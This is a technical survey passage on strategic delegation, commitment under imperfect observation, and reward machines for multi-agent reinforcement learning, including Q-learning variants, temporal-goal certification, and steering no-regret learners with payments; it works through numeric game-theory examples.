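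Hiring an agent can itself be informative. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which a proposer makes either a low offer, which gives the responder 1 and the proposer 5, or a high offer, which gives the responder 5 and the proposer 1. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person accepts even the low offer, so the proposer makes the low offer.

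The responder may instead hire an agent under a "tough" contract, which pays the agent for rejecting low offers and accepting high ones, or a "weak" one, which pays it for accepting anything. The proposer sees whether an agent was hired but not the contract. A high offer is worthwhile if the proposer thinks the contract is tough with probability at least 4/5. There are equilibria with and without delegation, but Koçkesen and Ok argue that those without it are unreasonable, because hiring an agent costs money and a responder has no reason to spend it on a weak contract that leads to the same low offer.

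*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) also describes cases in which secret delegation helps. The benefit depends on whether the agent is given incentives or instructions, whether the players can repeat the game, and how likely the rival is to observe the contract.

This all assumes that the contract is fixed. If the proposer makes a low offer anyway, the responder loses 1 by letting the agent reject it. The responder and the agent would both gain by cancelling the contract and sharing that 1, and a proposer who expects this has no reason to fear a tough agent. Koçkesen and Ok assume that the contract is not renegotiated. A published reward machine has the same weakness if its owner can replace it during the game.

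### Imperfect observation

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight errors in observation eliminate the advantage of moving first. Suppose the rival gets a report of the owner's contract that is wrong 1% of the time. In an equilibrium without randomisation, the rival is already certain which contract the owner chose, so it dismisses any contrary report as an error. The owner therefore has no reason to distort its manager's reward.

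van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this depends on excluding randomised strategies. When the errors are rare, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions in a laboratory, with the following payoffs for a leader and a follower.

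| | Follower gives way | Follower holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader commits to high output** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader chooses moderate output** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

With perfect observation, the leader commits to high output and earns 4.80. With a 1% error rate, the only equilibrium without randomisation has the leader choosing moderate output and the follower holding firm, which gives the leader 3.20. In the mixed equilibrium near the original outcome, the leader commits to high output 99% of the time. The follower always gives way after a report of high output, and about half the time after a report of moderate output. Because the leader occasionally chooses moderate output, the follower has a reason to pay attention to the report.

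Each version of the experiment had twenty leaders, who played five rounds against changing opponents. With a 1% error rate, the number who committed to high output rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With a 10% error rate, it rose from 7 to 14. Slight noise thus did not destroy the first-mover advantage, though players took longer to discover it when there was more noise. The theoretical results in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?* (Schlag and Oechssler, 2001) are less favorable, however. Most of the many learning and evolutionary processes it examined can lead to the equilibrium without the advantage.

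A cost of observing has a similar effect to errors. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower must pay even a small amount to see the leader's action, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the action were hidden. The value of commitment returns if players are not perfectly rational, which Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) consider the normal case in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*. A follower chooses not to look only if it is certain what the leader has done, and real players usually have some doubt about others' preferences or rationality. An owner's reward specification should therefore be easy to check as well as public.

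### Agents that may not pursue their owners' goals

Even a visible, permanent reward has no strategic value if the agent doesn't act on it. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies people (principals) who each delegate to a machine (an agent), and separates an agent's alignment from its capability. Alignment is measured by putting the utilities of principal and agent on a common scale and converting the distance between them to a score, from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. Capability is the share of the attainable payoff that the agent secures. For example, an agent that gets 3 when its actions could yield anything from 0 to 4 has a capability of 3/4.

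Perfect scores on both measures do not guarantee good outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma played once, two perfectly aligned and capable agents both defect, and their principals get 1 each instead of 3. Sourbut and colleagues call this a cooperation problem, as opposed to a control problem, in which an agent fails to serve its own principal. They do not focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agent. When principals respond in this way, a principal can do better with a less aligned agent. The manager with a bonus of 3 per unit is less aligned with its owner than one who maximises profit, yet earns the owner 18 instead of 16.

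A related question is whether people should describe their goals honestly to their own agents. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) proves that the most a person can gain by misreporting equals the agent's "within-range regret". This is the difference in value to the person between the best action any report could get the agent to take and the action an honest report produces.

Suppose an agent bids whatever value its user reports. The item is worth 10 to the user, and the competing bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the competing bid, bidding 10 is optimal, so the regret from reporting truthfully is 0. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, bidding 10 never yields a profit. Reporting 5 instead would win half the time for a profit of 5, so the regret from reporting truthfully is 2.5.

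Restrictions on an agent can also give its user a reason to lie to it. If a safety rule limits bids to 40% of the reported value when the best bid is 50% of the true value, the user does best by overstating the value by a quarter. Dube proves that honesty is never optimal when a restriction shifts the agent away from the best available action under an honest report but leaves that action available through some other report. In tests with language models from five providers under such a bid cap, users could gain by exaggerating with every model.

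These results hold the other agents' behaviour fixed, so they leave out strategic delegation. If the rival's output is fixed at 4, no instruction to a loyal manager earns the owner more than "maximize profit". If the rival can see the instruction and respond to it, a different instruction can earn the owner 2 more.

### Paying the rival instead

An owner who controls its own player's moves can also commit to transferring utility to other players. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) considers a leader who announces both a strategy and a transfer for each outcome. With one follower and no randomisation, the best commitment is easy to find. For each outcome, the leader calculates how much the follower could gain by choosing differently and offers that amount. The leader then picks the outcome that leaves it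 with the most utility after the transfer.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the follower always gains 1 by defecting, so the leader must pay it 1 to cooperate. The leader prefers to commit to defecting while paying the follower to cooperate, because this leaves the leader with $4 - 1 = 3$, compared with $3 - 1 = 2$ if it commits to cooperating. The follower then gets $0 + 1 = 1$ and cannot do better. The copying reward also gives its owner 3 in its cooperative equilibrium, but the rival gets 3 as well.

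Some goals require both parts of the commitment. In this example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, each cell lists the leader's payoff first:

| Follower's choice | Leader plays Top | Leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Middle** | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| **Right** | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Without commitments, the players choose Bottom and Middle, and the leader gets 0. Suppose the leader commits to playing Top a third of the time and to paying the follower 1 whenever the outcome is Bottom and Left. Each of the follower's three choices is then worth 2/3 to it on average. If the follower chooses Left, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume when it is indifferent, the leader averages $-1 \times 1/3 + (2 - 1) \times 2/3 = 1/3$. The leader could not get a positive payoff from payments alone or from a committed strategy alone.

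With one follower, a computer can find the best commitment in polynomial time, even if the leader randomises. With two followers who choose simultaneously, the problem is NP-hard, even if the leader has only one action and can influence them only through payments. It is hard because the followers may randomise. If they couldn't, a computer could work out the payments needed for each outcome separately. If the leader can also send the followers signals that coordinate their choices, linear programming can find the best commitment for any number of players.

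## Reward machines when the players learn

Methods for computing a reward machine need a complete description of the game, and they assume that the players respond by playing an equilibrium. Robots and programs often start without that description and learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The usual model is a stochastic game, in which the probability of each next state depends on the current state and every player's action. The players rely on estimates from experience instead of a known game, and a learning rule replaces the assumption of equilibrium. Whether they reach an equilibrium, and which one, depends on that rule.

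### Q-learning with a machine for each player

In Q-learning, a player keeps a table of values $Q(s, a)$. Each entry estimates the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. After each step, the player moves the entry for the action it took slightly towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state. This is unreliable when several players learn at once, because the value of an action depends on the other players' behaviour, which changes as they learn.

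Hu, Gaglione and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines in Stochastic Games*, adapted the method to two players who each have a reward machine. The machines describe tasks that the players already have, but a designer's payments would enter the game in the same way. In their algorithm, QRM-SG, the state is augmented to $(s, v_1, v_2)$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the machines' states, and each entry covers both players' actions. After a step in which player $i$ receives $r_i$ and the state becomes $(s', v_1', v_2')$, the update is

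$$Q_i(s, v_1, v_2, a_1, a_2) \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\,Q_i(s, v_1, v_2, a_1, a_2) + \alpha \Big( r_i + \gamma \sum_{b_1, b_2} \pi_1(b_1)\,\pi_2(b_2)\,Q_i(s', v_1', v_2', b_1, b_2) \Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ form a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, a one-shot game whose payoffs are the current table entries at the new state. To compute this equilibrium, each player keeps one table for itself and one for its opponent, so it must see the opponent's machine state, actions and rewards.

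Hu and colleagues prove that the tables converge to equilibrium values under three conditions. The players must try every combination of states and actions infinitely often, and the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. The third condition, which is much more restrictive, is that either every stage game met during learning has a global optimum, where both players get their highest payoff at once, or every one has a saddle point, an equilibrium where neither player would be hurt if the other changed strategy. The players must also use that optimum or saddle point in their updates.

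The stag hunt has a global optimum, and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a saddle point. Some games have neither. For example, two robots might earn 2 and 1 if both choose the first dock, 1 and 2 if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose different docks. The condition also covers stage games built from estimates the players are still learning, so nobody can check it in advance.

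Correct values do not guarantee good play either. When a QRM-SG player is not exploring, it takes the most probable action in its computed equilibrium instead of randomising. In matching pennies, for example, it would show the same side of the coin every time.

The experiments use a variant of Pac-Man on a 6 × 6 grid. Each player earns 1 for catching the other, but may do so only after visiting certain bases in order. The second player only has to reach its own base first, while the first player's task varies:

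| Case | What the first player must do | Episodes QRM-SG needed |
|---|---|---|
| I | Visit its own base, then the rival's, then catch the rival | About 7,500 |
| II | As in I, but return to its own base before the catch | About 1,000 |
| III | As in II, with the rival starting at one of two random places | About 1,500 |

Only one of the four comparison methods reached the equilibrium, and only in Case I, after 12,000 episodes, although the paper's abstract states that the baselines failed in all three cases. The method that succeeded replaced the machine state with a list of the events that had occurred so far. Such a list cannot record a second visit to the same base, which probably explains why the method failed in Case II.

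These results show the value of tracking a task's stages, but they are a weak test of strategic learning. Hu and colleagues placed the second player so far from its base that the first can always destroy the base in time. At equilibrium, the first player wins whatever the second does.

Later work relaxes some of QRM-SG's assumptions. Meshkat Alsadat and Xu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Non-Cooperative Stochastic Games Using Large Language Models*, let the players learn the reward machines too. GPT-4o proposes an automaton for each task. When observed rewards contradict a player's current machine, the algorithm stores the episode as a counterexample and looks for the smallest machine that fits all the stored counterexamples. If the proposed automaton caused the contradiction, the algorithm queries GPT-4o again, up to 20 times, and after that learns from episodes alone.

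The guarantee therefore holds even if every proposal is wrong, but it requires long episodes. For two players on a 6 × 6 grid and a five-state machine, each episode must have at least 46,656 steps. The players must also share their observations.

### Reusing one step for every machine state

Counterfactual updates avoid much of the many-fold increase in experience that a machine with many states seems to require. After each real step, the player also computes the reward and next machine state that the step would have produced from every other machine state, then updates the entries for all of those states. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this works for a single agent because the machine does not affect how the environment responds to an action, so one observed move is a fair sample for every machine state.

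The gain is large for machines that rarely give rewards. In the delivery example, a machine that rewards every 34th delivery has 68 states, and an ordinary learner receives no reward until its 34th delivery. With counterfactual updates, the first delivery through the right corridor already updates the entry for a robot that has made 33 deliveries.

With opponents, the validity of this shortcut depends on what the table stores. For values over joint actions, the relevant probability is

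$$p(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2),$$

which does not involve the machine state $q$. One observed step is therefore a fair sample for every $q$, however the opponents choose their moves. For values over player 1's own actions, the relevant probability is

$$\sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s, q)\; p(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2).$$

If the opponent's strategy $\pi_2$ depends on $q$, a step observed in one machine state is a biased sample for another.

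Suppose a guard at the office door admits a robot only if it has coffee, and the machine gives a reward of 1 for a delivery. The robot tries the door nine times without coffee for every time with it. With own-action values, each refusal also updates the entry for a robot with coffee, as if the guard would have refused that robot too. The estimated immediate reward for trying the door with coffee tends to 0.1, although the true reward is 1.

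A joint-action table correctly stores 1 for "try, admit" and 0 for "try, refuse". The robot still has to predict the guard's move, and it must learn to do so separately for each machine state, from real visits to that state. If the robot instead stores values only for its own actions, it can weight each reused step by the probability of the guard's action in the imagined machine state divided by its probability in the actual one. Refusals then get a weight of 0 in the "has coffee" state, but the robot has to know or estimate the guard's strategy.

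In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Subramanian, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) combine counterfactual updates with opponent modelling, which predicts what the other players will do. In their algorithms, CROM and QROM, each player knows its own machine but not the others'. The researchers prove convergence for versions that store values in tables, and report that the algorithms needed less experience than existing methods in cooperative, competitive and mixed games.

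### Learning strategies for temporal goals

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments. Each player has a goal, written in a version of LTL for finite plays, and must achieve it with at least a given probability. For example, a player may have to eat an apple and never get zapped, with probability at least 0.8. The method has four steps.

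1. Compile each goal into a finite automaton that tracks progress towards it.
2. Form a product whose state contains the game state, every automaton's state and the number of steps so far.
3. At the end of each episode, give a player 1 if its automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is then exactly the probability that it achieves its goal.
4. Train the players, freeze their strategies and test them on new episodes.

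The product preserves equilibria among strategies that depend on the game state, the automaton states and the time. Each such strategy corresponds to a memoryless strategy in the product, and the two give every play the same probability. This holds for each player separately, so a player who deviates gains the same amount in the original game and in the product.

Discounting can distort the goals if episodes end early. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a limit of 100 steps, certain success at the last step is worth $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. A 40% chance of success after one step is worth 0.396, so the learner prefers the 40% chance. Adalat and colleagues show that a discount factor of at least $(1 - \xi)^{1/H}$ keeps the distortion below $\xi$ for episodes of at most $H$ steps. For $H = 100$ and $\xi = 0.05$, this bound is about 0.9995.

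They also prove that Nash-Q, the table-based method that QRM-SG builds on, converges under a milder condition than that of Hu and colleagues. The condition is that small errors in the stage games that learning finally reaches do not cause a jump in the payoffs of the selected equilibrium. The two-dock game violates this condition if the selection rule picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, because both equilibria total 3 and a small error can switch the choice. Nash-Q finished within 96 hours only on the smallest of the eight test games. The other games required neural networks or other methods without such a guarantee.

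A certificate for a player's goal comes from the test episodes. If the player succeeds in a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ independent episodes, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true probability lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of $\hat{p}$. For 1,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.05$ the margin is 0.043, so certifying a threshold of 0.8 requires success in at least 84.3% of episodes. This holds however the players learned their strategies.

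The table shows results for the best-performing learner and player in each game, averaged over five training runs. The last column is the sum of the improvements players found when each retrained against frozen opponents.

| Game | Player's goal | Required | Achieved | All players certified in all runs? | Gains from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, two players | Guard keeps intruder from target | 0.1 | 0.979 | No | 0.000 |
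| Capture, two players | Intruder avoids guard and collisions | 0.5 | 1.000 | No | 0.000 |
| Pursuit, three players | Intruder reaches target without collision | 0.1 | 0.975 | No | 0.008 |
| Capture, three players | Intruder avoids guard and collisions | 0.8 | 0.969 | No | 0.002 |
| Coins | Collect own colour first | 0.4 | 0.503 | Yes | 0.044 |
| Repeated stag hunt | Establish lasting coordination | 0.9 | 1.000 | Yes | 0.000 |
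| Apple harvest, four players | Eat an apple, never get zapped | 0.8 | 0.817 | No | 0.206 |
| Territory | Make the first claim | 0.25 | 0.923 | No | 0.031 |

Only two games had every player meet their threshold in every run. In the stag hunt, both players have the same goal, so neither has an incentive to hunt hare. Some of the failures were unavoidable. In the two-player capture game, the guard is supposed to catch the intruder with probability 0.3, but Adalat and colleagues calculate that an intruder who plays well can hold that probability to about 0.13.

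That calculation also shows a problem with the last column. In a two-player game with randomised strategies, the lowest value the intruder can hold the guard to is also the value the guard can secure. The trained guard caught the intruder in almost none of the test episodes, so it could have gained about 0.13 by playing its best strategy. That gain is well above the tolerance of 0.05 that Adalat and colleagues set for an approximate equilibrium, but their search found a gain of 0.000.

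In the harvest game, a deviating player had only 1,536 steps to search for a better strategy, and one episode can last 1,000. The tests of the new strategies were also small. For a test with two players and 32 episodes, Adalat and colleagues calculate an error margin of about 0.52, and they warn that low scores do not establish stability. High scores are more informative, though noise can inflate them. The certificates of success are therefore much stronger evidence than the measurements of stability.

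Several of the learners also use counterfactual updates with action values that cover only the player's own actions. When Adalat and colleagues correct the reused steps, they account for changes in the player's behaviour but not in its opponents' behaviour, so the bias in the guard example could remain.

### A designer that learns

A designer who does not know how players will respond to incentives can try some out and watch what the players learn. In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026) test this on Clean-up, a game in which five harvesters depend on someone removing pollution. The designer may recruit up to five cleaners and sets a tax that transfers part of the harvesters' rewards to the cleaners. No harvester may end up worse off than before, and the cleaners must at least break even.

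Every trial requires training all the players again, so the designer can run only a few. Molina Concha and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to choose the next trial, the one expected to give the most information about good, feasible contracts. With 20 trials per run, the best contract they found had five cleaners and a tax of 4%. The harvesters' return rose from 30.27 to 49.96, and the cleaners earned 0.28.

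This contract consists of just two numbers. Even in the delivery example, with four locations and payments of 0 or 1, there are $2^8 \times 2^8 = 65{,}536$ ways to fill in the table of a two-state reward machine. A trial-and-error search over machines would need to exploit their structure.

Other designers adjust payments while the players are learning, and usually assume that the players are "no-regret" learners. A player's regret after $T$ rounds is how much more it would have earned by making the best single choice in every round, given what the others actually did. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than $T$, typically in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$.

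Such learners can make a one-player machine work where it fails against strategic players. In the stag hunt, suppose the designer promises to pay the first hunter 2 whenever it hunts stag alone, and nothing otherwise. The following argument is deduced from the definition of regret and is not a published theorem.

- The first hunter now earns 2 from stag and 1 from hare, whatever the second does. Each round of hare adds 1 to its regret compared with always hunting stag. If its regret is at most $\sqrt{T}$, it hunts hare in at most $\sqrt{T}$ rounds.
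- The second hunter loses 1 each time it hunts hare beside a stag hunter, and saves 1 each time both hunt hare. Since the latter happens at most $\sqrt{T}$ times, it leaves the first hunter alone in at most $2\sqrt{T}$ rounds.
- The designer therefore pays at most $4\sqrt{T}$. That is 400 over 10,000 rounds and 4,000 over a million, so the average payment falls from at most 0.04 per round to at most 0.004.

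Strategic players could defeat this scheme by threatening to hunt hare forever. Regret is calculated with the other player's moves held fixed, so a no-regret learner will not carry out such a threat for long or give in to one. Agents that plan for each other's reactions may not behave this way.

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) proves general results of this kind for designers who can pay every player. If a target action is only as good as the alternatives, the designer needs to add a small bonus $b$ per round to make it better. Over $T$ rounds, the bonus costs up to $bT$ per player, but a smaller bonus lets players make more mistakes, up to about $\sqrt{T}/b$. Setting $b = T^{-1/4}$ balances the two, so total payments grow like $T^{3/4}$ and the average payment per round falls like $T^{-1/4}$.

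Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed total budget is not enough. In the stag hunt, both hunters could hunt hare except when the designer offers a lone stag hunter at least 1, in which case one of them would hunt stag and collect the payment. The budget would soon run out, and both would go back to hare having built up little regret.

In games with several moves per round, players are harder to steer if the designer sees only the moves they make, not their full strategies. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, no fixed cap on the payment per round is then enough to steer them. Steering works if the cap can grow like $T^{1/8}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, with average payments that fall like $T^{-1/8}$. A reward machine's payments also depend only on the course of play, and its budget is fixed, so the negative result applies to it.

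Average payments that shrink over time are enough only when the target is some kind of equilibrium. To hold players at an arbitrary point, the designer must keep compensating them for what they lose by staying there, so *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) uses payments that grow in proportion to time.

The designer does not need to know the players' payoffs in advance. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates these payoffs from the players' responses to payments, computes the best equilibrium for the designer and steers the players towards it. The designer must know the rules of the game and be able to recommend actions. The average payment falls slowly, roughly like $T^{-1/8}$ over $T$ rounds. Ignoring constants, it takes 100 million rounds to reach 0.1.

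### Noisy rewards

If a machine's rewards are noisy, a player trying to infer the machine may mistake random variation for a new machine state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) handles this by allowing each output to vary within a fixed range. When an episode is inconsistent with the current machine, the algorithm first tries to shift the machine's outputs to fit all the recorded counterexamples. It searches for a machine with a different structure only if that fails. Finally, it sets each output to the average of the observed rewards.

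For example, if noise can change a payment by at most 0.2, payments of 0.9 and 1.15 for the same kind of delivery are consistent with a single output of 1. A payment of 0 is not, so the machine must have another state to distinguish that delivery from the other two.

Noise that averages to 0 leaves expected payoffs, and therefore the equilibria, unchanged, but it slows learning. Detecting a difference of $d$ in average reward through noise of size 1 takes roughly $1/d^2$ observations. In the inspection game, the scheme with blocks of $k$ rounds gives the inspector only $1/k$ more per round for inspecting, so a learner would need about 100 rounds to notice the difference when $k = 10$ and 10,000 when $k = 100$. The machines that cost the designer least are therefore the slowest to take effect.

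### Hidden states and triggered events

So far, every player could work out the machine's state, but hiding it can help the designer. Suppose that in each round of the inspection game, the machine offers 1.1 for an inspection with probability 0.6, and only the inspector knows when the offer is made. The inspector gains 0.1 by inspecting in those rounds and idles in the rest. A firm that cannot tell the rounds apart would average $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$ by cheating, which is less than the 1 it gets by complying, so it learns to comply.

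The designer then receives $4 - 0.6 \times 1.1 = 3.34$ per round, more than the limit of 3 that applies when it pays for inspection in every round. If the firm could see the machine's state, it would cheat in the unpaid rounds and the designer would get only $0.6 \times 4 - 0.66 = 1.74$.

Other players may also be able to trigger the events a machine reads. In the Pac-Man experiments, a player that reaches its own base sets back its rival's progress. This is not a problem in principle, because the product game includes such moves. The danger comes from events the designer's model leaves out, such as a rival pushing the delivery robot into the forbidden corridor or fooling the sensor there.

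The machine that enforces "never enter $r$" permanently stops giving reward after one recorded visit, so a single push into $r$ or false reading would remove the robot's incentive to deliver or to stay out of $r$. A machine that resumed rewards after ten correct deliveries would limit the damage, but it would also resume them after deliberate visits. One deliberate visit would then leave the robot's long-run average reward unchanged, so the machine could no longer enforce the rule.
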